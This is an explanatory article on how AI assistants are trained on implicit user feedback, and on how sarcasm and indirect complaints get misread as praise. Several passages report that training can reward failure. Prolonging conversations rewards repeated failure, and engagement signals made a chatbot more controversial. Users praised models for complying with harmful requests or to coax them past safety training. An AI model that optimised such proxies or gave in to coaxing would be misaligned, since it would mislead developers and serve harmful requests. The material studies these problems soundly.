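# Learning from sarcastic, ironic and implicit user feedback

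## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from how users reply?

Companies can continue training AI assistants after release, using users' reactions. A user may thank the assistant, rephrase the request, point out a mistake, or discard the result. Nobody has marked these reactions as good or bad, so software has to infer whether the user was satisfied, and developers then train the assistant to produce more of whatever seemed to satisfy users. This inference is unreliable when people don't write what they mean. Verbal irony is saying something while meaning something else, often the opposite, and expecting the listener to notice. Sarcasm is verbal irony used to criticise. If the software treats sarcastic praise as sincere, training will reinforce the response that the user was criticising.

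Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet of invoices. The assistant removes them but also overwrites the formulas in the totals column. The user replies, "Perfect, exactly what I needed today." A colleague who could see the screen would easily recognize the sarcasm, but a training system may have only the text, which reads as praise.

### The learning loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on user reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version and distil them into reward signals. They use these signals to calculate how to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. They then test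 the adjusted model, and if it shows no significant regressions, they release it and start again.

The spreadsheet reply would pass through the same stages. First, the system logs the request, the response and the follow-up, meaning the user's next message after a response. This record is accurate, since the user did write "Perfect". In the reading stage, software assigns the follow-up a polarity, positive or negative. The user meant "Perfect" negatively, but if the software relies on the literal wording, it will label the follow-up positive. The reward stage turns that label into a number, say +1 where a correct reading would have produced −1. The update then makes the response more likely in similar situations, including the overwriting of formulas. Every stage after the reading works as designed, but on a false input. Tests before release might still catch the damage, but only if they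 include a spreadsheet whose formulas should be preserved.

One misread reply among thousands will barely change a model, but consistent misreading is more worrying because it pushes the model in the same direction each time. It can also make the figures developers use to check their work look better than they should. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that users of the retrained Composer sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. That figure alone could mean that fewer users were unhappy, or that the software failed to recognise some of their complaints. But 2.28% more of the model's edits also stayed in users' code, and since that measure does not depend on anyone's tone, it is more likely that fewer users were unhappy.

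### Rewards, reward models and preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces varied outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example from another Cursor model, which suggests the programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is greater than one in four. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. Pressing a key to accept an edit is a clearer signal than a written reply, because people don't do it sarcastically.

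Users give no usable reaction to most responses. Developers can fill the gap with a reward model, a second model trained to predict the reward a response would earn. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained one for *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), using a million chatbot responses, some of which users had marked with a heart emoji, the "Love Reaction". Their reward model estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart, so it can score responses that no user has seen. A pattern of wrong labels will therefore affect the scores of many responses besides the mislabelled ones.

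Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, which in the simplest case the model learns to imitate. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, fine-tuned three models on 8,448 examples in which the user had reacted positively. If the spreadsheet exchange had been included in such a set as praise, the model would have been trained to overwrite formulas. Complaints can also supply examples. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model write replacements for responses that users had objected to, then fine-tuned on those replacements.

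Other methods learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same request with one marked as better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users create such pairs without being asked when they rephrase a request, provided the second answer is better than the first.

### Ratings and replies

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction drawn from what users say or do without being asked to rate anything. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Han and colleagues call the Love Reaction implicit, although the user has to press and hold a message to leave one, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a written "thank you" explicit. For the problem of misreading, the useful distinction is whether software has to interpret the user's behaviour.

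Developers want implicit feedback mainly because ratings are so scarce. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a Love Reaction. At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 professional developers over nine weeks and some 36,000 conversational turns. The developers rated about 0.6% of the turns with a thumb up or down, whereas automated analysis of their messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. In general-purpose chat the yield looks higher still: Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 of 223 conversations that they read by hand, and Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of user messages in the later turns of long conversations. (These percentages count different things, turns in some cases and whole conversations in others, so they show the order of magnitude and little more.)

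Ratings are scarce partly because the tools for giving them are poorly designed. In a study with eBay, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Tahaei (2026) reviewed the industry's rating tools and found them hard to discover, unclearly worded and designed with little attention to what users gain from giving feedback. Better tools might bring in more ratings, but users would still have to stop what they are doing to give them. Liu and colleagues cite this disruption as their reason for studying implicit feedback.

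Replies also come from real work. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Composer, observe that a company can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. A reply also often contains information that the response alone lacks. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), an early attempt to have a chatbot learn from its own conversations, gives the example of a user who answers "What are you talking about?" The size of the benefit varies. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), adding the user's next message raised a classifier's accuracy at detecting satisfaction from about 75% to about 95% on one dataset, with satisfied and dissatisfied users weighted equally. The people in that dataset had to write out what was wrong with a bad response. The improvement was much smaller on conversations with ordinary users, who didn't have to do this.

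Many users leave no reaction, and their silence is ambiguous because a contented user who never reacts leaves the same record as a disappointed one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an observed reaction, such as copying a response, as the product of two hidden factors: whether the user liked the response and whether that user reacts to anything.

### Precision, recall and F1

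Researchers grade the reading stage by comparing its output with human judgement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues marked 101 pieces of feedback in the conversations they read by hand. Their automatic method flagged 134, of which 58 were correct. Precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, was 58 out of 134, or 0.43. Recall, the share of real items that the method found, was 58 out of 101, or 0.57. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.49 here. F1 falls closer to the lower of the two figures, so a method cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one clear case.

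None of these figures measures whether the method got the polarity right. An extractor could find every complaint and still label half of them as praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this separately and found no case in which their method confused positive with negative feedback. That is mildly reassuring, but only nine of the 101 pieces were positive. They had also designed their categories so that a labeller could apply them from the text without much interpretation, which sarcasm requires. If the human labeller and the software both label a sarcastic "thank you" as praise, their shared mistake counts as agreement and raises the score.

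### Three uses of a reading

The harm from misreading a user's reply depends on how the developer uses the reply. The most immediate use is to change the current conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that language models can often repair an answer after the user's follow-up, for example by finding the faulty part of a program when the user reports an error. An assistant that took the spreadsheet reply literally might answer "Glad I could help!" The user would be annoyed and would probably write again more bluntly, but the harm would be limited to that conversation.

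A second use of replies is to measure how well a product is working. After Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, developers found a component that flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks" in users' messages. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American, in *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, that the signal does not alter the model's behaviour and is "just a product health metric". Misreading a message would therefore distort the metric and could mislead people who act on it, but would not change the model.

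Of the three uses, only training builds the error into the model, so it also affects users who are never sarcastic. Composer and the router in GPT-5 are among the products that learn this way. The router chooses which model should handle a query, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trains it continuously on signals that include users switching models.

A reading of users' replies collected for one purpose can easily end up serving another. Han and colleagues use their reward model both to judge whether a new version is fit for release and to train the next one. Nam and colleagues propose their sentiment measure both for user research and for selecting training data. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Scientific American that a signal gathered for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product. Kleine Buening and colleagues train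 directly on the model's own reading of the follow-up. They compare the probability the model assigns to each token of its original response before and after it has the follow-up, then train it towards the second set of probabilities. No separate software labels the reply as positive or negative, so a model that misses sarcasm in conversation would presumably miss it in training too.

### Three ways to misread a reply

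In the spreadsheet case, sarcasm is read as praise. This error does the most direct damage because it rewards a failure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues write that positive feedback "can usually be recognized at the vocabulary level", from words like "great" or "thank you", but sarcastic users choose the same words. Even software built to detect sarcasm can fail. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system that looks for a gap between a remark's literal sentiment and the sentiment expected under social norms. It classed this sarcastic line as sincere: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The system scored the literal meaning at 0.80 and the norm, under which praise is welcome, also at 0.80, so it found no gap. A reader who knew the publication could have told that the line was sarcastic, just as someone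 who checks the totals column can tell what "Perfect" means.

Genuine praise is also rare. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. With so little real praise, even a modest number of sarcastic complaints misread as praise would make up a noticeable share of the apparent approval.

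An indirect complaint conveys dissatisfaction without stating it, through a hint, a polite question or a repeated request. The spreadsheet user might have asked, "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?" If software classifies the question as neutral, the failure adds nothing to training, and the data over-represents people who complain bluntly. If software classifies it as engagement, training rewards the failure. Developers partly decide the classification in advance, by convention. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for clarification as mildly negative, because the answer left something out. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as positive, because they may indicate an involved user. Both are sensible guesses about the average question, but the same question could count as negative under one scheme and positive under the other. Conversation length is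 an even cruder sign of engagement. Nam and colleagues found that at Google, conversations with negative sentiment were the longest, at about 10 turns, against 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones.

The opposite mistake is to treat sincere abuse or friendly banter as a complaint about the response. Some people insult chatbots whatever the chatbot does, and some swear when they are delighted. A filter that only matches words cannot tell "holy shit, it works" from a curse at a broken build, so a good response loses reward. Nam and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their software classed pasted error messages as negative, although the harsh wording came from a compiler and the developer had expressed no opinion. They added a step that separates the human-written text from the log.

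A system can interpret a user's reply correctly and still learn the wrong behavior from it. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a model had rightly refused one. Both the praise and the complaints were sincere. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such complaints, 0.3% of a dataset of roughly 186,000 examples. When they trained the smaller of their two reward models without this correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test cases where refusal was right, but rose from 72% to 97% on harmless requests that deserved an answer.

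## How is satisfaction read from what users say and do?

Developers use five broad kinds of software to infer user satisfaction: keyword lists, sentiment classifiers, language models that sort follow-ups into categories, language models that score a conversation against a written rubric, and programs that ignore the wording and record what the user does. Three replies to the spreadsheet assistant show how these methods differ. If the assistant removes the duplicate rows and leaves the formulas alone, the user writes, "Thanks, exactly what I needed." If it overwrites the formulas, a sarcastic user writes, "Thanks, exactly what I needed today." A more patient user with the same problem writes, "Could you remove the duplicate rows, please, and keep the formulas in the totals column?" The entries in this table are predictions based on how each method works, not test results.

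| Method | Sincere thanks | Sarcastic thanks | Polite repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list for swearing | No record | No record | No record |
| Sentiment classifier | Positive | Probably positive | Probably neutral |
| Sorting into categories | Positive | Probably positive | Negative |
| Scoring against a rubric | Positive | Positive, unless the model notices the sarcasm | Close to zero |
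| Behaviour (does the user keep the edited file?) | Positive | Negative | Negative |

### Keyword lists

The crudest method searches messages for listed words. Claude Code, whose source code leaked on 31 March 2026, uses such a list. Kim's *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) includes "frustration regexes" (patterns for matching text) among the finds, and a commenter on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) reproduced the whole pattern. It consists mostly of expletives and abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", along with "horrible", "awful" and "so frustrating". When a message contains one of these, the program records that the user was negative.

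None of the three spreadsheet replies contains a listed expression, so the pattern flags none of them. A sarcastic user criticizes through the contrast between friendly words and a bad result, and the pattern can match only the words. It also misses many blunt complaints. It matches "useless", "terrible" and "broken" only directly after an expletive, and it does not match "that's wrong" at all. Because the pattern contains no words of praise, sarcasm would be counted as approval only if a developer treated every unflagged message as a satisfied one.

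The pattern would flag delighted swearing, such as a Slashdot reader's "wtf! It is working!", as well as "Thanks, that saved me an awful lot of time."

Kim told Scientific American that matching text costs almost nothing, whereas running a language model over every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the count appears on a dashboard as one sign of whether people are having a good experience. A list can miss most complaints and still be useful for that purpose. If one unhappy user in twenty swears, and that proportion stays the same, twice as much swearing means twice as many unhappy users. The comparison fails if the proportion changes, for instance because a new release attracts customers who don't swear at work.

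Tangermann also quotes a developer, Rahat Chowdhury, who found a fuller mood classifier in the code, one that runs only for Anthropic employees. When it detects frustration, the program asks the employee to share the transcript. This uses an unreliable guess more carefully, since the employee can say that nothing is wrong.

### Sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier estimates whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate each developer message on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to numbers from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). To check the results, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of messages, with the surrounding conversation in view. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.72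 is good but still reflects noticeable disagreement.

The classifier matched the two researchers' agreed labels for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. It was least reliable on positive messages, which would include sarcasm read literally. Sarcasm may not be the cause, though, because a message like "Great, now add a test" can sound pleased when the user is just moving on.

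The polite repeated request has a neutral tone, so a classifier could label the tone correctly and still miss that the assistant had failed. Nam and colleagues also compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that developer came back in the following four. The correlation was 0.15, which means sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation. A close match was unlikely because people keep or abandon a tool for many reasons, but the result gives little support for treating tone as a measure of satisfaction.

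*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) combines the vocabulary of the user's next message with a DeepSeek model's rating of the response from 1 to 5. The study treats gratitude as a sign of satisfaction, so the sarcastic thanks would still count in the assistant's favour. But if the rating model detected the missing formulas, warm thanks alongside a rating of 1 would at least show that the two signals conflict.

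### Sorting replies into categories

Researchers can ask a language model what the user is doing with the reply instead of asking it to judge tone. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues defined four negative categories and one positive category for this, which later researchers have kept using. The table shows how many cases of each Don-Yehiya and colleagues found when they read 223 conversations by hand.

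| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains what to change | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the response should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
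| Positive feedback | Confirms that the response was good, or gives thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

This works clearly better for polite repeated requests. "Could you remove the duplicate rows, please" contains no negative word, but anyone who can see the user's previous message can tell it is the same request. The category depends on how the two messages relate, so the user's politeness does not affect it.

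The definition of positive feedback includes thanking the assistant, so it doesn't help classify the sarcastic thanks correctly. A capable language model might still recognise the sarcasm and label the message "make aware without correction", but nothing in the instructions would prompt it to look for sarcasm.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software prompts a language model to quote the words that contain feedback and name the feedback's category. A script then discards any quotation that does not appear in the user's messages, to guard against invented feedback. The software found 58 real cases of feedback and put 38 of them in the right category.

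Liu and colleagues tested the same categories under harder conditions, labelling every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were there to compare models. Two of the researchers, who had studied the guidelines, independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and lowest, at 0.60, for the exact category.

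GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse, with a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9% at spotting feedback in whole conversations. For every 100 messages with feedback, it found about 36 and wrongly flagged about 23 others. The older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues raised precision to 76.0% but lowered recall to 27.0%. When the model was given only short excerpts that ended in feedback, its recall rose to 69.2%, so part of the difficulty was finding the right message in a long conversation.

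Low recall matters most for indirect complaints because the software probably misses them more often than blunt ones. Developers would then get a biased sample as well as less data. For example, if the software found 30 of 50 blunt complaints and 6 of 50 indirect ones, overall recall would be 36%, close to what Liu and colleagues measured, but five-sixths of the complaints reaching developers would be blunt. Equal recall for both kinds could produce the same overall figure, so the size of the bias is unknown.

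Praise can mislead even when software labels it correctly, because some users praise models for complying with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues used an automatic measure of toxicity to compare 1,000 prompts that led to praise in each collection with random prompts and with prompts that led to complaints. Those that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones in both collections. Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to get past a model's safety training and praised it to coax it further. Such praise works as an instruction for the next response and is weak evidence of the last one's quality. This was one reason Liu and colleagues based their main training experiments on complaints.

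A related limitation is that many complaints concern one person's taste. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person to ask for pasta may want bacon. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) set aside positive feedback and had a language model decide which of the remaining cases should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9% of them. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%. About half the complaints that software extracts may therefore be accurate reports of dissatisfaction, but developers still shouldn't use them to change the model for all users.

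### Scoring against a written rubric

Assigning one category to each message discards a lot of what happens in a conversation. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, a method that looks for twenty signs of how satisfied a user is at once. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, developed it on Bing Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down.

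SPUR has three steps. GPT-4 first reads a rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses the lists from many conversations into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction, working in batches because the lists are too long for one prompt. Finally, GPT-4 applies the rubric to a conversation that nobody has rated. It gives each sign 0 if it is absent, or a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. If *sᵢ* is the score for the *i*-th sign of satisfaction and *dⱼ* the score for the *j*-th sign of dissatisfaction, the result is

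*R* = (*s₁* + ... + *s₁₀*) − (*d₁* + ... + *d₁₀*),

which can range from −100 to 100.

For Copilot, the signs of user satisfaction include gratitude, positive feedback, engagement, further questions and a lack of frustration. The signs of dissatisfaction include repetition, errors, negative feedback, changing the topic and ending the conversation suddenly. All twenty signs correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some are still surprising. For example, an item headed "Correction" counts towards satisfaction, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat corrections as negative.

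With invented scores, the sincere thanks might earn 8 for gratitude, 7 for positive feedback and 5 for absence of frustration, so *R* = 20. The sarcastic thanks would also get 20 if GPT-4 took it literally. The polite repeated request might lose 7 for repetition, but its politeness would earn 5 for absence of frustration and the item for making a task request might add 3, so *R* = 1. In this scheme, politeness can cancel the evidence of a failure, which could not happen with the five categories.

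The rubric helped GPT-4 predict ratings. With about 400 rated Copilot conversations to learn from, SPUR reached an F1 of 75.4%, against 68.3% for GPT-4 without a rubric. (The F1 here is an average weighted by how common each rating was.) An off-the-shelf reward model scored 52.7%. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because reward models are usually trained on ratings from outsiders rather than from the people trying to get something done. They also found that rubrics do not transfer well. On three sets of conversations with task-oriented chatbots, F1 was on average 13% higher with a rubric learned from the chatbot's own conversations than with the Copilot rubric.

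SPUR could in principle learn about sarcasm. If a user writes "thanks a lot" and presses thumbs-down, the first step can use that as an example of sarcastic thanks. But none of the ten signs of dissatisfaction in the Copilot rubric concerns irony. This may be because few sarcastic users also leave a rating, or because the summarising step keeps only common patterns.

Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would cost too much, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce its judgements on two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback. Given one conversation that GPT-4 had marked as containing gratitude and one that it had not, the gratitude classifier ranked the first higher 97.5% of the time. This measures agreement with GPT-4, so if GPT-4 marks sarcastic thanks as gratitude, a classifier that copies it well will too. A week of running the classifiers in Copilot showed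 that users gave more of their praise through the thumb buttons and more of their criticism in writing, so a company that looked only at thumbs would overestimate satisfaction.

Newer work tries to judge satisfaction for a particular person. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), an evaluator estimates the score a specific user would give a response, using that user's earlier interactions. This could help detect sarcasm, because "thanks, brilliant" is more likely to be sarcastic from someone who has never thanked the assistant before than from someone who ends every conversation that way.

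### What users keep, read and scroll past

Behaviour can distinguish a sincere thank-you from a sarcastic one, which the other methods confuse. A user who meant it keeps the edited spreadsheet, while a sarcastic user restores the earlier version. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, acceptance rates can help managers understand how satisfied developers are with its suggestions. But acceptance can be ambiguous, since a programmer may accept an edit as a starting point and then rewrite most of it. It also can't be measured when there is nothing to accept, as when someone asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War.

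For such conversations, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to infer preferences from how people read. They collected 1,336 questions from 59 paid workers, who chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models about them. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second, along with an estimate, made through the worker's webcam, of where the worker was looking. In 695 cases, the worker saw two responses side by side and chose the better one.

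Reward models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The responses came from strong models and seldom contained obvious errors, so the text gave little indication of which one people would prefer. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data overall, especially for long responses, because readers had to move the mouse to the text to scroll. Gaze data contributed more for short responses, which didn't require scrolling.

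The 64% may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and ask at least three questions, which ordinary users do not have to do.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to how useful a reward model would be. When Chang and colleagues used their reward models to train eight small language models, the version without gaze data raised the average quality score by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. The more accurate version with gaze data raised it by 0.19, and a text-only reward model by 0.12. (Another language model did the scoring.)

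Mouse movements avoid the problem of sarcasm, but they reveal only a weak preference between two responses. A user may read slowly because the answer is absorbing or because it is confusing. Collecting the data is also intrusive, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Complaints that users never state

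Most of these methods work only if the user shows some sign of displeasure. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how often the user's next message contains one. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after a marked response. Matching users' own marks is a harder test than matching other readers' labels, because a user can be disappointed and not show it.

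Saito and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score 17.8%. A small language model trained on part of the data scored 33.1% from the user's message alone, the best result with that input. GPT-5.1, which was given instructions but not trained on the data, scored about 26%. The same small model scored 32.0% when it saw only the assistant's response, so the user's words added very little. Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable, because the data include nearly identical messages that one user sent after a disappointing response and another sent after a satisfactory one.

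More context did not always help. When GPT-5.1 was given the assistant's response as well as the user's message, its score dropped to about 20%. In one case, the assistant explained how to write a search function and the user replied with a line of code. GPT-5.1 apparently treated the abrupt change as a sign of annoyance, but the user was not dissatisfied.

Rephrasing is the best-studied sign of an unstated complaint, and the most common category in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count. One of Saito and colleagues' users asked how to uninstall a program, received general advice, and wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". The message contains no criticism, but the user had marked the advice as dissatisfying. Another asked for an Instagram biography and then wrote only "SHORTER". To catch such cases, the researchers tried methods that detect unusual changes between a user's consecutive messages.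 Adding the previous message raised one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. It helped with messages that were short, about 10 words on average, and differed in style from the one before.

A method that looks for changes between messages will miss a dissatisfied user who repeats a request in the same style. One such user wrote "10 more" and then "5 more". An ordinary classifier detected the dissatisfaction, but the change-based method did not. It could also miss the polite spreadsheet user if both requests were equally courteous. Repetition can also suggest dissatisfaction that the user did not report. A Japanese user looking for a television programme corrected the assistant with "No, that's the one currently airing", but had not marked the response as dissatisfying. The change-based method had no clear advantage in the Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations, but there were only 52 of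 these in total, too few to say whether language was the reason.

A refinement can look like a new question. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing follow-ups into two groups. Refinements, which try to fix the response, count as negative, and messages that move on count as positive because the user is assumed to have got what they wanted. This scheme would correctly count the polite repeated request as negative. It would probably miss the complaint in "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?" and count it as positive, because it looks like a new topic.

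People also find it hard to tell a request for clarification from a new question. One user told a model, "I am interested to know how you work", received a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software labeled this a request for clarification. The researchers had considered it a new question, but conceded that the software's label could be justified.

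**Abandonment** is ambiguous because satisfied people leave too, and session logs don't record why a user left. SPUR's Copilot rubric counts a sudden end as a sign of dissatisfaction, which is reasonable if the user was halfway through a task. But someone who asks for a boiling point has no reason to stay after reading it. A blogger writing as Rentier Digital describes a similar problem with Claude Code's report on a user's own sessions, which put the blogger's satisfaction at 83%. The report counted as friction both the sessions the blogger had given up on and those the blogger had deliberately ended to start afresh after spotting a mistake early.

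**Silence**, or continuing without comment, is even weaker evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 instances of feedback. Even if each instance responded to a different error, users let 37 errors, or 77%, pass without comment. Suppose that a modern assistant fails 10% of the time, and that users say nothing about 77% of its failures and 99% of its good responses. Out of 1,000 responses, users would say nothing about 77 failures and 891 successes. The failure rate among those responses is 8%, compared with 10% overall, so a developer can infer almost nothing from a user's silence. People may complain more readily to today's assistants, which would make silence a little more informative.

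**A long conversation** may mean that the user is interested or that the assistant keeps failing. SPUR counts engagement and further questions as signs of satisfaction, which they probably are when someone is exploring a subject. But Nam and colleagues found that the longest conversations at Google were the negative ones. Their scoring method may explain part of this pattern. They averaged the sentiment of all the messages in a conversation, and most messages were neutral, so a single irritated message could pull the average below zero. Longer conversations offer more opportunities for an irritated message, but also for a pleased one, and the positive conversations were much shorter. Repeated failure therefore probably explains some of the difference, at least among programmers at work, and a system trained to prolong conversations would be rewarded for failing repeatedly.

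## How are models trained on these readings, and do they improve?

Developers train on users' reactions in three main ways. Polarity methods make the responses that users praised more likely and the ones they criticised less likely. Content methods use the details of a complaint to write a better response, then train the model on that response. Hindsight methods need no label, because they compare the probability the model assigns to its own response with and without the user's follow-up in its context.

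### Rewarding praise and penalising complaints

The simplest polarity method is to fine-tune on responses that users praised. KTO, which Liu and colleagues tested on chat logs, also uses responses that users complained about. Each response is marked desirable or undesirable, and training makes the desirable ones more probable and the undesirable ones less so. KTO suits chat logs because it doesn't need pairs of responses to the same request, and users usually see only one response per request.

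The label is the only information KTO uses about the user's reaction, so sarcastic praise that software labels as sincere has the same effect as real praise.

A lot depends on which user behavior is counted as approval. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for social conversation. They tried several measurable signals as proxies for satisfaction, including whether the user replied at all, whether the reply was long, and whether it sounded joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict, from the conversation so far and a candidate response, whether the signal would follow. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate responses and picked the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's weights.

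| What the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new response, minus the share in which they preferred the ordinary one. Choosing responses that would get any reply made the chatbot more controversial, possibly because provoked users write back. Crowdworkers most liked the responses chosen to get long replies, but these were unfriendly more often than the ordinary ones. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 responses per row. The rise in unfriendly responses would then be only seven responses, which could be due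 to chance. The halving of controversial responses under the joy signal is less likely to be due to chance.

Unfortunately, the joy signal is also the most vulnerable to sarcasm. "Perfect, exactly what I needed today" has six words and sounds happy, so it would probably count as a success. It would fail the 20-word test, but only because it is short. As Pang and colleagues acknowledge, a long reply can be a tirade, which would pass the test.

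In a field experiment with a robot, the choice of signal also changed what the system learned. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, installed a small guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and let it learn how fast to speak and how much to say. It learned to favor different settings depending on whether they rewarded it for high ratings, for conversations that ended with thanks or a farewell, or for conversations of at least two turns.

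### When thanks becomes a lesson

Neither of these experiments trained a model repeatedly on misread reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) came closer, although its users were simulated. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a user reacted to each attempt in words. A separate model read the reactions and decided which attempts had succeeded. Each night the small model was fine-tuned on the attempts judged successful, and it used the new weights the next day.

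The training data for the model that read the reactions included sarcastic and politely unhappy replies. A larger model wrote these replies and labelled the training data. On reactions held back for testing, the reader accepted only 2.9% of those the larger model considered negative. Even so, three of the five runs with this reader collapsed. On the first night of each, the reader had counted polite messages from users who had given up as successes. Someone who warmly thanks an assistant for trying makes no complaint, so the reader could score the message as approval.

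Even a low error rate can make many of the lessons wrong if most attempts fail. The reader classified only 30% of the test reactions. When Kongsilp left booking and ordering out of its training and then tested it on those tasks, it accepted 8.1% of the negative reactions. Suppose the shopping model fails 24 of its 30 tasks, and the reader accepts 8.1% of the failures and 30% of the successes. It would then pass on about two failures and two successes, so about half of that night's lessons would be wrong. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse performance (rank correlation −0.81).

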